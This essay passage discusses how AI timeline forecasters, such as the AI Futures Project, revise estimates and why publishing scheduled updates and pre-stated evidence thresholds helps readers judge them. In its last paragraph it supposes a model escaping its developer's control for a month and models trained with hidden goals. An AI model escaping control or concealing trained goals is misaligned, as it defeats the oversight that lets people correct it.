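A forecaster can also promise to keep publishing the estimate as it changes. The AI Futures Project does this for the dates at which it expects AI to reach certain milestones. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his date by a similar amount.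 In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* made a much larger change. All its forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029.

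Readers can use such a record, but not a single number, to test whether forecasters are using all the evidence they have. If they are, nobody should be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Someone whose evidence justifies moving from 10% to 30%, but who is embarrassed to move so far at once, might publish 20% now and 25% next quarter, and readers could predict the next rise. The project's three revisions in 2026 all moved its dates earlier. If earlier and later were equally likely each time, three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasters have been updating too slowly. Before those revisions, they had moved their dates later.

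News reports misrepresented that earlier change. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarizes a January 2026 post in which the project corrected reports about its revised dates and explained that its authors had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. The scenario's title probably added to the confusion. A forecaster who expects the press to report a revision as a retreat has a reason not to revise.

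Changing one's mind gets harder as a forecaster gains allies and a cause. The AI Futures Project also publishes proposals for regulating AI, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. If new evidence made the danger look smaller, he would have to say so to senators, donors and colleagues who had acted on his earlier view. Caplan, with his unbroken record of winning bets and his open scorn for the idea of extinction by AI, would find it just as hard to become worried. Few participants changed their minds even in the 2022 tournament, where they used pseudonyms.

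A fixed schedule makes it easier to revise a forecast, because readers expect a new figure each quarter and don't treat it as an admission of error. People who state a p(doom) seldom keep such a schedule. They could also name in advance the results that would change their estimate. Someone at 10% might say that they would go down to 5% if researchers could reliably detect hidden goals that other researchers had trained into a model, and up to 20% if a model escaped its developer's control for a month. If either happened and the figure stayed at 10%, readers could ask why the forecaster hadn't made the promised change.
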